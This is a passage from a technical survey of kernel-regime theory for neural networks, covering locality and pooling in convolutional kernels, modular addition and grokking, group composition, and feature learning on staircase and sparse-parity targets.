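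For two pixels in the same patch, the tree has three connections, so the index is 3/4 + 2/4 = 1.25. For two pixels in different blocks of 64, their paths meet only at the top, so the tree has six connections and the index is 6/4 + 2/4 = 2.

A fifth-degree polynomial in the pixels of a single patch also has index 2 (3/4 + 5/4). In a fully connected network its index is 5. At 256 pixels, ignoring constant factors, an index of 2 means about 65,000 samples and an index of 5 means about a trillion. A long-range quadratic function has index 2 in both networks, so the number of samples it needs does not fall.

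Another of Xiao's theorems shows that, with zero ridge and about d^r samples, the regression learns the eigenfunctions with an index below r and none of those above it. Because the theorem determines the order of magnitude of each eigenvalue, it shows that functions of nearby pixels are easier to learn, whereas the family sizes give only a minimum. The theorem holds as d grows, for independent patches that are each uniform on a sphere, a fixed number of layers, and activation functions that leave no gaps in the spectrum. Real images violate the independence assumption because neighbouring patches are strongly correlated.

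### Tests with kernels and trained networks

Xiao tested the predictions on artificial images of 256 pixels. The target was an equal mixture of eight eigenfunctions with different degrees and distances. Xiao compared three architectures: a fully connected network with four hidden layers, a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and patches of 16 pixels, and one with four convolutional layers and patches of 4 pixels. Xiao tested each one both as exact kernel regression, with up to 327,680 samples, and as a finite network trained by stochastic gradient descent on all 327,680 samples.

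The fully connected network learned only the linear and quadratic components. The network with two convolutional layers also learned a short-range cubic component and part of a quartic one. With four layers, kernel regression made good progress on a fifth-degree function of a single patch, and the trained network learned it completely. The other two architectures made no progress on it.

The learning order mostly followed the index, with one clear exception. In the four-layer architecture, the fifth-degree function and a long-range quadratic function both have index 2. Kernel regression learned the quadratic function first, but the trained network learned it after the fifth-degree function and even after a component with index 2.25. Xiao suspects this is an effect of stochastic gradient descent. The tests on trained networks measured training steps at a fixed number of samples, so only the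 kernel experiments directly test how many samples each function needs.

Pooling adds invariance to a kernel that already has locality. Xiao proves that averaging the final layer over w positions reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of w. With unlimited data, it does not reduce the training time. In networks trained on 327,680 samples, pooling made no visible difference for the six easiest components of a shift-invariant target, but it helped with the seventh, which has index 2.5. With four times as many samples, the benefit for the seventh component disappeared.

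In a larger test, Xiao trained two versions of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The usual version pools over all positions before the output layer, and the other keeps the positions separate. With an eighth of the 1.28 million training images, the pooled version reached 57.7% accuracy and the other reached 38.4%. With all the images, they reached 76.5% and 74.5%. So pooling also helps a practical network most when data are scarce. But the version without pooling has many more output weights, so the gap may not be due to invariance alone.

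### Hierarchical kernels at a fixed input size

Xiao's theorem covers polynomials of fixed degree as the image size grows. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, keep the image size fixed and study how fast the error falls as the number of samples grows. In their main case, each patch is a vector of two pixel values with norm 1, so a single angle describes it. The kernel's eigenfunctions are waves in these angles.

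The network connects the patches in a tree. For each wave, e is the number of patches in the smallest block of this tree that contains every patch the wave depends on. Cagnetta and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel's eigenvalue falls with the wave's frequency q as q^(−(1+e)). For a fully connected network, e always equals the total number of patches P, even if the wave depends on only one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) presents the same theorem, which also covers networks in which only the output layer is trained.

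This difference largely removes the curse of dimensionality for local targets. Let P = 100, and suppose the target depends on one block of two patches and has a square-integrable first derivative. With the best choice of ridge, the guaranteed error falls as n^(−0.40) for the convolutional kernel and n^(−0.02) for the fully connected one. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes about 300 times as many samples with the convolutional kernel and 10⁵¹ times as many with the fully connected one. The same rate holds for a sum of such local functions, so the target can depend on the whole image as long as it does not combine distant patches nonlinearly.

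The advantage requires the patches to be close together in the tree. If a target combines only the first and last patches, the smallest block containing both is the entire image, and the advantage disappears. A convolutional network with a single hidden layer cannot learn such a function because it can only represent sums of functions of single patches. A deeper network can represent functions of the whole image.

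Cagnetta and colleagues checked the predicted rates with kernel regression, drawing random targets from one hierarchical kernel and learning them with another. The measured learning curves closely followed the predictions, which also held in tests with overlapping patches. To see how much their simplifications matter, they trained two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The standard version reached 62% accuracy, and one without pooling or overlapping patches reached 53%.

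Cagnetta and colleagues also consider targets produced by a deep convolutional network with random weights. At infinite width, such a target is a draw from a Gaussian process, and the best method is regression with that process's kernel. Even this method's error falls no faster than n^(−3/P), so with 100 patches a tenfold reduction takes about 10³³ times as many samples. These targets have the same hierarchy as the network that learns them, but they contain arbitrary functions of the whole image. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that such targets are poor models of real tasks, which networks do learn efficiently. They suggest studying more restricted compositions of simple functions, but their preliminary results indicate that a convolutional network in the kernel regime cannot learn these efficiently either.

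## Modular addition and rotated digits

To build invariance or locality into a kernel, we have to know the structure of the task in advance. In two well-studied tasks, adding numbers modulo p and recognizing rotated digits, the structure is a cyclic group, and a standard network has to learn it from examples. Irrep dimensions give no useful bound for rotated digits, as we might expect, since all the complex irreps of a cyclic group have dimension one. They do give a strong bound for modular addition, because the bound depends on the kernel's symmetry group, which is much larger than the cyclic group of the task.

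### Relabelling the numbers

Addition modulo p takes two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, adds them, and keeps the remainder after division by p. The sums form a table with p rows and p columns, which has 12,769 entries when p = 113. The learner sees n entries and has to fill in the rest. The input is usually one-hot, a list of 2p numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks a and another that marks b.

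The table has a cyclic symmetry. If we add s to a and t to b, the sum increases by s + t. The irreps of these shifts are the waves e^(2πi(ka + lb)/p). If a kernel had only this symmetry, every wave could have its own eigenvalue.

A fully connected network's kernel has far more symmetry. One-hot inputs all have the same length, and the dot product of two of them is the number of positions, a and b, in which they match. The kernel therefore takes only three values, h(0), h(1) and h(2), for zero, one and two matches. Permuting the values of a and, separately, those of b doesn't change the number of matches, so 5 and 6 are no more similar under the kernel than 5 and 80.

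Any function of a and b is a sum of four parts: a constant, a function of a that averages to zero, a function of b that averages to zero, and a remainder that averages to zero over every row and column. Functions of one symbol that average to zero form the standard irrep of the permutations, with dimension p − 1. The remainders are spanned by products of one such function of a and one of b. Since we can permute a and b independently, they form an irrep of dimension (p − 1)².

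For a fixed c, let the target be 1 if a + b = c and 0 otherwise. The sum c occurs once in every row and column, so subtracting 1/p makes all the row and column averages zero. The centred target therefore lies entirely in the irrep of dimension (p − 1)². Since DL ≤ n, learnability L requires at least (p − 1)²L entries. For p = 113, full recovery requires at least 12,544 of the 12,769 entries, or 98% of the table, and learnability 1/2 requires at least 6,272.

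The argument uses only the fact that each answer occurs once in every row and column. Any other table with this property, such as a completed sudoku grid, is therefore just as hard for the kernel to learn as addition, even if it lacks addition's regularity.

The eigenvalue of the large family is (h(2) − 2h(1) + h(0))/p². *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the kernel of a network with one hidden layer and quadratic activations. For Gaussian input weights, the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights has h(0), h(1) and h(2) in the ratio 4 : 6 : 12. Scaling this part to trace 1 gives the following eigenvalues for p = 113.

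| Functions | Number | Eigenvalue of each | Share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Depend on a only | 112 | 0.0015 | 0.17 |
| Depend on b only | 112 | 0.0015 | 0.17 |
| Average to zero over every row and column | 12,544 | 0.000026 | 0.33 |

A transformer usually uses the same embedding for a number in both positions, so its kernel stays unchanged only if a and b are relabelled in the same way. These shared relabellings form a smaller group, under which the large family splits into smaller irreps. For odd p, almost all of the centred target lies in one of these, which has dimension p(p − 3)/2, or 6,215 for p = 113. The bound falls by about half, which makes sense because a + b and b + a are the same sum.

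### What the kernel predicts for a missing sum

The learnability bound averages over the whole table, including the training entries, so a kernel that memorizes 70% of the table can have a learnability of about 0.7 and still predict the other 30% no better than chance.

For a fully connected kernel, we can see directly what happens on the missing entries. We can write the kernel as

k = h(0) + (h(1) − h(0)) · (number of matches) + (h(2) − 2h(1) + h(0)) · (1 if both match, otherwise 0).

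For a pair outside the training set, the last term is zero, so the prediction is a constant plus a number that depends on the row and a number that depends on the column. No function of this form can represent addition modulo p.

Its errors follow a pattern. Suppose we run a separate regression for each possible answer c and choose the answer with the highest score. Each answer occurs only once in each row and column of the addition table, so if the entry (a, b) is missing, the correct answer doesn't occur among the training entries in row a or column b. Most other answers do, which raises their scores. The correct answer therefore tends to get one of the lowest.

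If only one entry is missing, we can calculate the error exactly. Let K be the kernel matrix for the complete table, y the list of correct values, m the missing entry, and e the correct value minus the prediction at m. The ridge is zero. If we fill in the prediction as the value at m, regression on the complete table returns the same function and gives entry m a weight of zero. So the m-th component of K⁻¹(y − eδₘ) is zero, where δₘ is 1 at m and 0 elsewhere. This gives

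e = (K⁻¹y)ₘ/(K⁻¹)ₘₘ.

Symmetry makes all the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ equal, so each is the average of 1/μ over the eigenvalues μ of K. If y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ_y, then

e/yₘ = (1/μ_y)/(average of 1/μ).

The prediction has the correct sign only if this ratio is below 1. The centred target belongs to the family with the smallest eigenvalue, so its ratio is above 1 (1.018 for the kernel in the table). With the constant 1/p added back, the correct answer scores −0.009 and each of the other 112 answers scores 0.009. Even when trained on 12,768 of the 12,769 sums, the regression ranks the correct answer to the remaining sum last. The same formula gives the −395 for parity at the missing corner of the ten-dimensional cube.

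### A theorem for every kernel with this symmetry

Mohamadi and colleagues prove a bound for any kernel method whose kernel stays the same under separate relabellings of a, b and the answers. With n training pairs, the expected squared error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p²)e^(2/(p − 1)).

The bound holds even if we know all the answers when we choose the weights on the kernel functions. For p = 113, the error stays above half the error of always predicting zero until the training set has about 6,160 pairs, or 48% of the table. Kernel methods therefore need to train on a constant fraction of the table, however large p is.

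The proof considers all the relabelled versions of the target together and shows that no set of n kernel functions can closely approximate most of them. Counting the dimensions of the irreps gives nearly the same formula, with (p/(p − 1))² in place of the slightly larger exponential. The result also extends to equations with m terms, which require training on a constant fraction of all pᵐ combinations.

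The theorem bounds squared error, but Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a classifier can have a large squared error and still choose the right answer every time. They conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy but do not prove it. The calculation for a single missing entry supports the conjecture, though it covers only kernel regression.

They also show that training with gradient descent or Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes, treats all relabelled tables alike if the initial weights are independent and identically distributed. This holds throughout training, even after the network leaves the kernel regime. The relabelling symmetry alone therefore does not make addition hard, and the theorem also requires the kernel to be fixed before training.

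### Sample counts for trained networks

Mohamadi and colleagues compare kernels with trained networks on two versions of the task. In classification, the network receives a pair (a, b) and chooses one of p answers. In regression, it receives one of p³ possible triples (a, b, c) and should output p if a + b = c and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Possible examples | Enough for a trained network | Necessary for a kernel |
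|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | p² | Order p^(5/3) | Constant fraction of p² |
| Regression | p³ | Order p² | Constant fraction of p³ |

The sample counts for trained networks leave out constants and logarithmic factors. They apply to networks with one hidden layer of squared activations, at least 8p hidden units, and a limit on the size of the largest weight. In the regression task, any such network has a small error on the remaining triples if it fits the training data exactly and its largest weight is nearly as small as possible. In classification, the network must also separate the correct answer from the others by a wide margin relative to its weights.

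A limit on the largest weight is a natural condition here because earlier work showed that AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay used in many grokking experiments, can only converge to solutions of a problem with such a limit. The theorems do not prove that training finds these solutions, so Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether it does, using gradient descent with a very small penalty on the largest weight. They found that this weight did not grow with p.

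One regression experiment used p = 47 and about 11,600 of the 103,823 possible triples (11%). The irrep for triples has dimension (p − 1)³ = 97,336, so a kernel could recover at most 12% of the centred target on average. The trained networks nevertheless generalized to unseen triples.

The gap is harder to see in classification at moderate p. These experiments used 2p^(5/3) pairs, which for p = 113 would be about 5,300, or 41% of the table. This fraction falls slowly as p grows, to about 20% for p near 1,000 and 2% for p near a million, whereas the kernel's minimum fraction does not fall.

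### The delay before generalization

Networks often fit the training set long before they do well on the rest of the table. Power and colleagues described this delay in 2022 and named it grokking.

Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the delay to the network leaving the kernel regime late. A kernel can memorize the training data for this task but can't generalize from it. They prove that the regression network's tangent kernel can fit n training labels exactly with a width of order n/p, up to a logarithmic factor. Below a width of n/(3p), some sets of labels are impossible to fit. A moderately wide network can therefore reach zero training error without changing its features.

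To test the explanation, they measured how much the tangent kernel changed from its initial value during training. The kernel changed very little until the network had fitted the training set, then changed by orders of magnitude more. A one-layer transformer trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs behaved the same way.

They also reduced the size of the initial weights. A network with very small weights has to change them substantially before it can fit the data, so it leaves the kernel regime earlier. Training took longer overall, but the gap between training and test accuracy shrank and eventually disappeared, so the delay is not inherent to modular addition.

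*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 70% of the pairs in the training set. It counts a run as grokking if the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing is longer than the time taken to fit it. Scaling up the initial weights, with the data, architecture and regularization unchanged, turned steady learning into grokking. For modular addition, this change occurred at about 0.4 times the reference scale.

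### Fourier features

After the delay, the networks solve the task using sine and cosine waves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer and found that it uses what they call a Fourier multiplication algorithm. Gromov had found explicit weights that let a two-layer network solve the task, in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Mohamadi and colleagues report that Gromov claims gradient descent finds this solution, but that their experiments did not seem to confirm it. They used a related Fourier construction to prove that a network with small weights can solve the task exactly.

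The method is easiest to follow in a network that squares its activations. Write w = 2πk/p for a whole number k, called the frequency. A hidden unit computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²,

where φ and ψ are phases. Expanding the square gives several terms, including cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ), which depends on a and b only through their sum. The unit contributes to the score of answer c with weight cos(wc + φ + ψ). The product of these two cosines contains the term

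½ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The phases cancel in this term but remain in the others, so the others average out over many units with evenly spread phases. Summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies k from 1 to p − 1 gives p − 1 if c is the correct answer and −1 otherwise, which is p times the centred target.

The network has found the eigenfunctions e^(2πik(a + b)/p), which are waves with the same frequency in a and b. There are p − 1 of these waves, or 112 for p = 113. The fixed kernel gives them the same eigenvalue as the rest of the 12,544 functions in their family. A kernel with all its trace in these 112 waves and the constant could learn the table from one example of each sum. One such kernel has the value 1 if two pairs have the same sum and 0 otherwise, but we would already need to know the answers to write it down.

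*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how a hidden unit specializes in one frequency. Random initial weights contain all frequencies, which then compete within each unit. Which frequency dominates depends on each one's initial size and how well its phases match between layers. The paper divides grokking into three stages, during which weight decay removes the remaining frequencies and turns a noisy Fourier representation into a clean one.

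### Learning the product of any finite group

Modular addition is the simplest case of group composition, the task of predicting the product of two elements of a finite group G. The 24 permutations of four objects also form a group, in which the product of two permutations is the result of performing one after the other. The order matters, so the group is non-abelian, and some of its irreps have dimension two or three.

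For a fixed kernel with one-hot inputs, this structure makes no difference. Each product occurs once in every row and column of the table, so the centred target lies in the irrep of dimension (|G| − 1)² of the relabelling group. For the 24 permutations, this dimension is 529 and the table has 576 entries, the same as for addition modulo 24.

The structure of G does affect what a trained network learns. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network with squared activations. They prove that, with probability one over the random initial weights, each hidden unit's components go to zero during training except those in one nontrivial irrep of G and its complex conjugate. For modular addition, each unit ends up with a single frequency.

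An irrep of dimension d assigns a d × d matrix to each group element, so the unit's Fourier coefficient for that irrep is also a d × d matrix. He et al. prove that this matrix ends up with rank one, so the unit uses only a small part of the irrep. The coefficients of the two input layers and the output layer also become aligned, which generalizes the matching of phases for waves.

The theorem for general groups does not determine how often units learn each irrep. For abelian groups, He and colleagues prove that a unit is equally likely to learn any nontrivial irrep under their random initialization. They also show that the initially dominant irrep almost surely stays dominant while the others shrink exponentially.

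In the experiments on permutations of four objects, more units learned higher-dimensional irreps, even though the training dynamics increase an energy whose maximum is greater for low-dimensional irreps. He et al. attribute this to the random initial weights, which tend to have larger coefficients in higher-dimensional irreps. The competition then amplifies this advantage. In a fixed kernel, by contrast, a higher-dimensional irrep's share of the trace is divided among more functions.

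The proof uses a simplified form of training that takes infinitely small steps, keeps the weight vectors at unit length, and minimizes an approximation to the loss that is accurate when the network's outputs are small. He and colleagues prove that training on the true loss follows nearly the same path for a limited time, but the convergence theorem concerns the limit of infinite time. The network also trains on the entire table, so the result explains which features it learns but not how many examples it needs to learn them.

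### Digits with a missing rotation

People can often recognize an object in an unfamiliar orientation because they have seen other objects turn. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) test whether a network can do the same. They rotate every MNIST digit through a full circle in equal steps. Nine of the digit classes appear in the training set in all orientations, and the tenth appears in all but the upright one. They then test the network on upright digits of the tenth class. It should recognize them if it has learned from the other nine classes that rotation does not change a digit's identity.

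The analysis begins with a simpler problem that can be solved exactly. The dataset contains two images from different classes, each in N orientations. All orientations of one image are labeled +1, and all orientations of the other are labeled −1. Kernel regression without a ridge penalty is trained on 2N − 1 of these images and predicts the label of the remaining one.

Here the kernel and the task share the rotation symmetry, but rotating an image does not change the labels. The labels therefore belong to the trivial irrep, which has dimension one and occurs twice, once for each image. The inequality DL ≤ n only requires at least one sample for full learnability, so the number of samples actually needed depends on the eigenvalues.

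Perin and Deny arrange the images in a ring that alternates between the two classes. If the similarity of two images depends only on how many steps separate them in the ring, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are the Fourier modes. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1, … are the mode with the highest frequency. Calling its eigenvalue μ_N, they find that the error at the missing image is

(1/μ_N)/(average of 1/μ).

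This is the same ratio as for a missing sum, and it has to be below 1 for a correct classification. In modular addition, the relabelling symmetry forces it above 1, but here symmetry doesn't determine whether it is above or below 1.

The eigenvalue μ_N equals an image's total similarity to its own class, including itself, minus its total similarity to the other class, so it is large when the classes are well separated. The average of 1/μ is large when some eigenvalues are close to zero. This happens when neighbouring orientations of an image look very similar, which makes the missing image easy to fill in from its neighbours.

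An example with four orientations per image shows both effects. Suppose every image has similarity 1 with itself and is equally similar to all images of the other class.

| Similarity after a quarter turn | Similarity after a half turn | Similarity to the other class | Error | Prediction (correct label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.39 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
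| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

In the first row, the regression assigns the missing image to the wrong class. Either moving the classes apart or making the orientations more alike corrects this. All three rows have the same symmetry group, irreps and labels.

When several orientations are missing, the errors are the solution to a small system of linear equations instead of a single ratio. Perin and Deny also derive a formula for one missing point under any finite group, including non-abelian ones. The formula compares the labels with the inverse of the kernel in each irrep, so the result again depends on the eigenvalues.

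### Tests on real digits and trained networks

The rotated images of two real digits do not form a perfectly regular ring, because their orientations are not evenly interleaved and some digits change more than others when rotated. Perin and Deny average the kernel matrix along its diagonals to make it regular, then apply the formula. They justify the averaging by experiment.

For pairs of MNIST digits in eight orientations, the formula closely tracked the exact error of the tangent kernel. This held for fully connected networks with one and five hidden layers, and for a convolutional network with a fully connected output layer. The formula also agreed qualitatively with the errors of a trained finite-width network. For fully connected networks, μ_N increased roughly in proportion to the distance between the average images of the two digits. The average of 1/μ was larger for digits that change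 little when rotated.

To get closer to the full problem, Perin and Deny used 13 images per class and averaged the formula over pairs of images. For two classes, the result correlated with the exact kernel error but differed from it in size. For all ten classes, it qualitatively reproduced how a trained fully connected network's accuracy rose with the number of orientations.

They also trained three ordinary networks on the full rotated dataset: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. With eight orientations, all three did well on new images in orientations they had seen for that class, but much worse on the missing orientation. Accuracy on the missing orientation rose gradually as the rotation steps became smaller, until the networks classified it well. This fits the kernel explanation, in which a network generalizes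 to the missing orientation from nearby ones. The kernel calculations do not include the vision transformer, so this similar pattern is the only evidence for that architecture.

Convolutional networks that pool over all positions are invariant to shifts, so they handled a missing shift perfectly. Some eigenvalues of their kernel matrix are zero, so the error formula also gives an error of zero. The same architecture made small errors on missing rotations, although it is not invariant to them. Perin and Deny suggest that rotated copies of a digit share local features, but they have no full explanation. The formula was also less accurate for missing rotations.

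Training the three networks for more than 1,000 epochs did not improve their accuracy on the missing orientation, so they showed no sign of the delayed generalization seen in modular addition. Perin and Deny conclude that these networks have no mechanism for transferring a symmetry from one class to another. They do not rule out that other architectures, datasets or initial weights could let a network learn the symmetry by changing its features.

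## Networks whose training changes the kernel

The minimum sample counts for large families all assume that the kernel stays fixed during training. With a fixed, rotationally symmetric kernel, even a cubic function of a single coordinate needs order d³ samples in d dimensions. A network that finds the relevant coordinate only has to learn a function of one variable, and for some such targets, order d samples are enough.

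### Mean-field scaling

A network with one hidden layer of N units adds up N terms of the form aⱼσ(wⱼ·x). Standard scaling divides this sum by √N, which keeps the untrained output at order 1 and leads to the kernel regime as N grows. Mean-field scaling divides by N instead:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x).

The untrained output is now close to zero, and the network can fit labels of order 1 only if many units adjust to the target. With a suitably larger learning rate, each unit's weights change by an amount that does not shrink as N grows, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

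### How learning one direction changes the eigenvalues

The simplest correction for finite width multiplies the whole kernel by a constant that depends on the data. Ringel and colleagues point out that this correction cannot explain how finite networks with mean-field scaling can learn the quadratic and cubic parts of a target from a number of samples proportional to d. The rescaled kernel is still rotationally symmetric, so it still needs on the order of d^ℓ samples to learn the degree-ℓ part.

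To do this, the kernel has to change shape. Suppose the target depends on x only through its component z along one direction w*. At initialization, the hidden weights have variance 1/d in every direction, and the kernel is a power series in x·y/d. Now let training increase the variance along w* by a factor D, with D much smaller than d. The kernel becomes the same series in

(x·y + (D − 1)zz′)/d,

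where z′ is the component of y along w*. We would get the same kernel by keeping the original weights and stretching the data by √D along w*. A function of degree m in z therefore has an eigenvalue about Dᵐ times as large as before. With d = 100 and D = 10, the eigenvalue of a cubic function of z rises from order 10⁻⁶ to order 10⁻³. The product of z and one other coordinate gains only a factor of 10, and functions that do not involve z gain nothing.

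Rubin and colleagues checked the rule for m = 2 numerically by amplifying one feature of a ReLU network's first hidden layer by a factor of D. The penalty on the square of this feature in the next layer fell as 1/D². When the data had very unequal variances, the rule held over a shorter range of D, but this range grew with the size of the network.

The linear part of the target starts the process by making the network's errors correlate with z. As long as they do, training stretches the distribution of hidden weights along w*. About d samples are enough to learn the linear part, and the stretching makes the higher-degree functions of z easier to learn. A fixed kernel gets no such benefit, because learning the linear part leaves the eigenvalues of the quadratic functions unchanged.

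### Staircase functions

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, work out which targets give a network such a starting point. Their inputs are uniform on the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the target depends on a few unknown coordinates z₁, …, z_P. Compare

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃ and h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any kernel method needs on the order of d³ samples to learn either function, whichever three coordinates the function depends on. A two-layer mean-field network trained by stochastic gradient descent, using each sample once, can learn h₂ but not h₁ from on the order of d samples.

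A function has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each one introduces at most one new coordinate. h₂ has the property because its products introduce z₁, z₂ and z₃ one at a time, but h₁ lacks it because its only product introduces all three at once. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ also has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks it because z₃ and z₄ are both introduced by the same product.

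We can see why the property matters by following one hidden unit, with output weight a and weights u₁, u₂, u₃ on the relevant coordinates. These weights start at about 1/√d, which is close to zero in high dimension. While the network's output is still small, gradient descent changes uᵢ at the rate

a · E[h(z)σ′(u·z)zᵢ].

Expanding σ′ in powers of u·z gives the early growth for h₂:

- u₁ grows at a constant rate because h₂ contains z₁.
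- u₂ grows at a rate proportional to u₁ because h₂ contains z₁z₂.
- u₃ grows at a rate proportional to u₁u₂ because h₂ contains z₁z₂z₃.

At training time t, the three weights are therefore proportional to t, t² and t⁴. For h₁, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so if all three start at zero, they stay at zero.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for learning from order d samples in this setting. It is also sufficient for almost every choice of nonzero coefficients. One exception is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, which stays the same when coordinate 1 is swapped with 2 and 3 with 4. The weights on coordinates 1 and 2 therefore stay equal throughout training, and the network gives z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ the same coefficient, although only z₁z₃ occurs in the target. With slightly different coefficients in the target, the two weights would not stay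 equal.

In the sufficiency proof, the hidden weights are trained for a short time and then frozen. Training only the output weights after that amounts to kernel regression with the learned kernel. For a target on P coordinates, there are 2ᴾ linearly independent functions of those coordinates, or eight for h₂. The proof shows that under the learned kernel, all of them have positive eigenvalues that do not depend on d, whereas under a typical fixed kernel, the eigenvalue of z₁z₂z₃ is of order d⁻³.

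The general proof uses a polynomial activation function of degree 2^(8P), or about 17 million for P = 3. For a simple chain like h₂, any sufficiently smooth activation works if its derivatives at zero up to order P are nonzero. Abbe and colleagues ran a simulation in 100 dimensions, training a network with 100 hidden units on a chain with four terms. The network learned the terms one at a time, in order of degree, and closely matched the predictions for infinite dimension.

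### Sparse parities

A k-sparse parity is the product of k unknown coordinates out of d, so it has no lower-degree term for the network to learn first. Gradient descent can still find the coordinates because the weights start near zero but not exactly at zero.

The number of samples needed for one gradient step can be estimated by comparing the gradient with its sampling noise. For a parity on a set S of k coordinates, the gradient of weight i is the average of χ_S(x)σ′(w·x)xᵢ. If i belongs to S, then xᵢ cancels one factor of the parity, and the average is the coefficient of σ′(w·x) on a product of k − 1 coordinates. If i does not belong to S, the product has k + 1 coordinates. There are about dᵐ products of m coordinates, up to a constant, and their squared coefficients sum to at most order 1, so a typical coefficient is of order d^(−m/2). The gradients of the weights in S are therefore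 larger than the others by a factor of about d. Averaging over n samples leaves noise of order 1/√n in each gradient. For the gradients of the weights in S, which are of order d^(−(k−1)/2), to exceed this noise, n must be at least of order d^(k−1).

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) compares earlier guarantees for trained networks. The table lists these guarantees next to the minimum number of samples the kernel needs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

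| Method | Order of the sample count | Value for k = 3, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed kernel (necessary) | dᵏ | 1,000,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, constant width (sufficient) | d^(k+1) | 100,000,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, leap analysis (sufficient) | d^(k−1) | 10,000 |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics (sufficient) | d | 100 |

The leap of a function is the largest number of new coordinates that any one of its products introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A k-sparse parity has leap k, and a staircase function has leap 1. The leap analysis shows that order d^(k−1) samples are enough to learn a function of leap k when k ≥ 2, which agrees with the calculation for one gradient step. Mean-field Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added noise on a mean-field network.

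The guarantee of order d^(k+1) is larger than the kernel's minimum, but gradient descent may need fewer samples than the guarantee, so this does not show that it is worse. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) proves a theorem with a similar limitation, for a network whose hidden weights are trained for one step before the output layer is trained alone. That first step needs a batch on the order of d · C(d, k − 1) samples, or 495,000 for k = 3 and d = 100, before constants and logarithms. This is no improvement on the kernel's dᵏ, but the network is much smaller. Its number of hidden units depends on k and the target accuracy, not on d, whereas a method with fixed features would need on the order of dᵏ features.

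### A bound from the probability that a random network fits

The staircase results concern particular training algorithms. Rubin and colleagues instead consider Bayesian neural networks, which describe the outcome of long training with weight decay and added noise. They use the probability that an untrained network already resembles the target to derive a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn it.

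Let the target g have mean square 1, and define the alignment of a network f as A = E[f(x)g(x)]. As with learnability, a good fit requires a value close to 1. Let P₀ and E₀ denote probabilities and averages over random networks, and let S be the sum of squared errors on the n training samples. After training with ridge σ², the probability that the alignment is at least α is

P(A ≥ α | data) = E₀[1(A ≥ α) · exp(−S/(2σ²))] / E₀[exp(−S/(2σ²))],

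where 1(A ≥ α) equals 1 if the alignment reaches α and 0 otherwise. The exponential is at most 1, so the numerator is at most P₀(A ≥ α). By Jensen's inequality, the denominator is at least exp(−E₀[S]/(2σ²)). Write E₀[S] = nv, where v is the average squared difference between a random network's output and a label. If both have mean square 1, v is 2. Combining the two bounds gives

P(A ≥ α | data) ≤ exp(nv/(2σ²)) · P₀(A ≥ α).

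For training to reach alignment α with probability close to 1, we therefore need approximately

n ≥ (2σ²/v) · (−log P₀(A ≥ α)).

In the kernel regime, this returns the inverse-eigenvalue rule. There, a random network's coefficient on an eigenfunction is Gaussian with variance λ. If the target is that eigenfunction, the alignment is this coefficient, so P₀(A ≥ 1) is at most exp(−1/(2λ)). With v = 2, the bound becomes

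n ≥ σ²/(2λ).

For an eigenvalue of 0.0002 and a ridge of 1, a random network has alignment 1 with a probability of at most e^(−2,500), and the bound is 2,500 samples. The learnability formula gives 1/3 at 2,500 samples and 1/2 at 5,000, so the bound has the right order of magnitude. As in Lavie and Ringel's bound for fixed kernels, the test distribution used to define alignment can differ from that of the training data.

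### Rare networks with a few unusual units

A finite network's output is not exactly Gaussian, and this can make high alignment much more likely. Ringel (2025), in *Patterns of Feature Learning and Their Sample Complexity*, illustrates the effect with the sum

A = Σ aⱼ³/√(15N),

where the aⱼ are N independent standard Gaussian numbers. As N grows, A approaches a standard Gaussian. With N = 100, the Gaussian approximation gives a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰ for A = 10. But a single aⱼ of 7.3 is enough to produce this value, and its probability is about e⁻²⁷. The most likely way to get an extreme sum is for one term to be extreme.

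Rubin and colleagues consider a two-layer network of N units with standard scaling and erf activations. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is the cubic z³ − 3z, scaled to mean square 1, where z is one component of the input. They compare three patterns in the hidden weights and estimate the negative logarithm of each pattern's probability, ignoring constant factors.

If all units stay random, the kernel is the original one and the cost is d³.

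Increasing every unit's variance along w* by a factor D adds a penalty of about D per unit, or ND in total. It also raises the eigenvalue of the cubic by a factor of D³, which reduces the remaining penalty to (d/D)³. The sum ND + (d/D)³ is smallest, at order (Nd)^(3/4), when D is about (d³/N)^(1/4).

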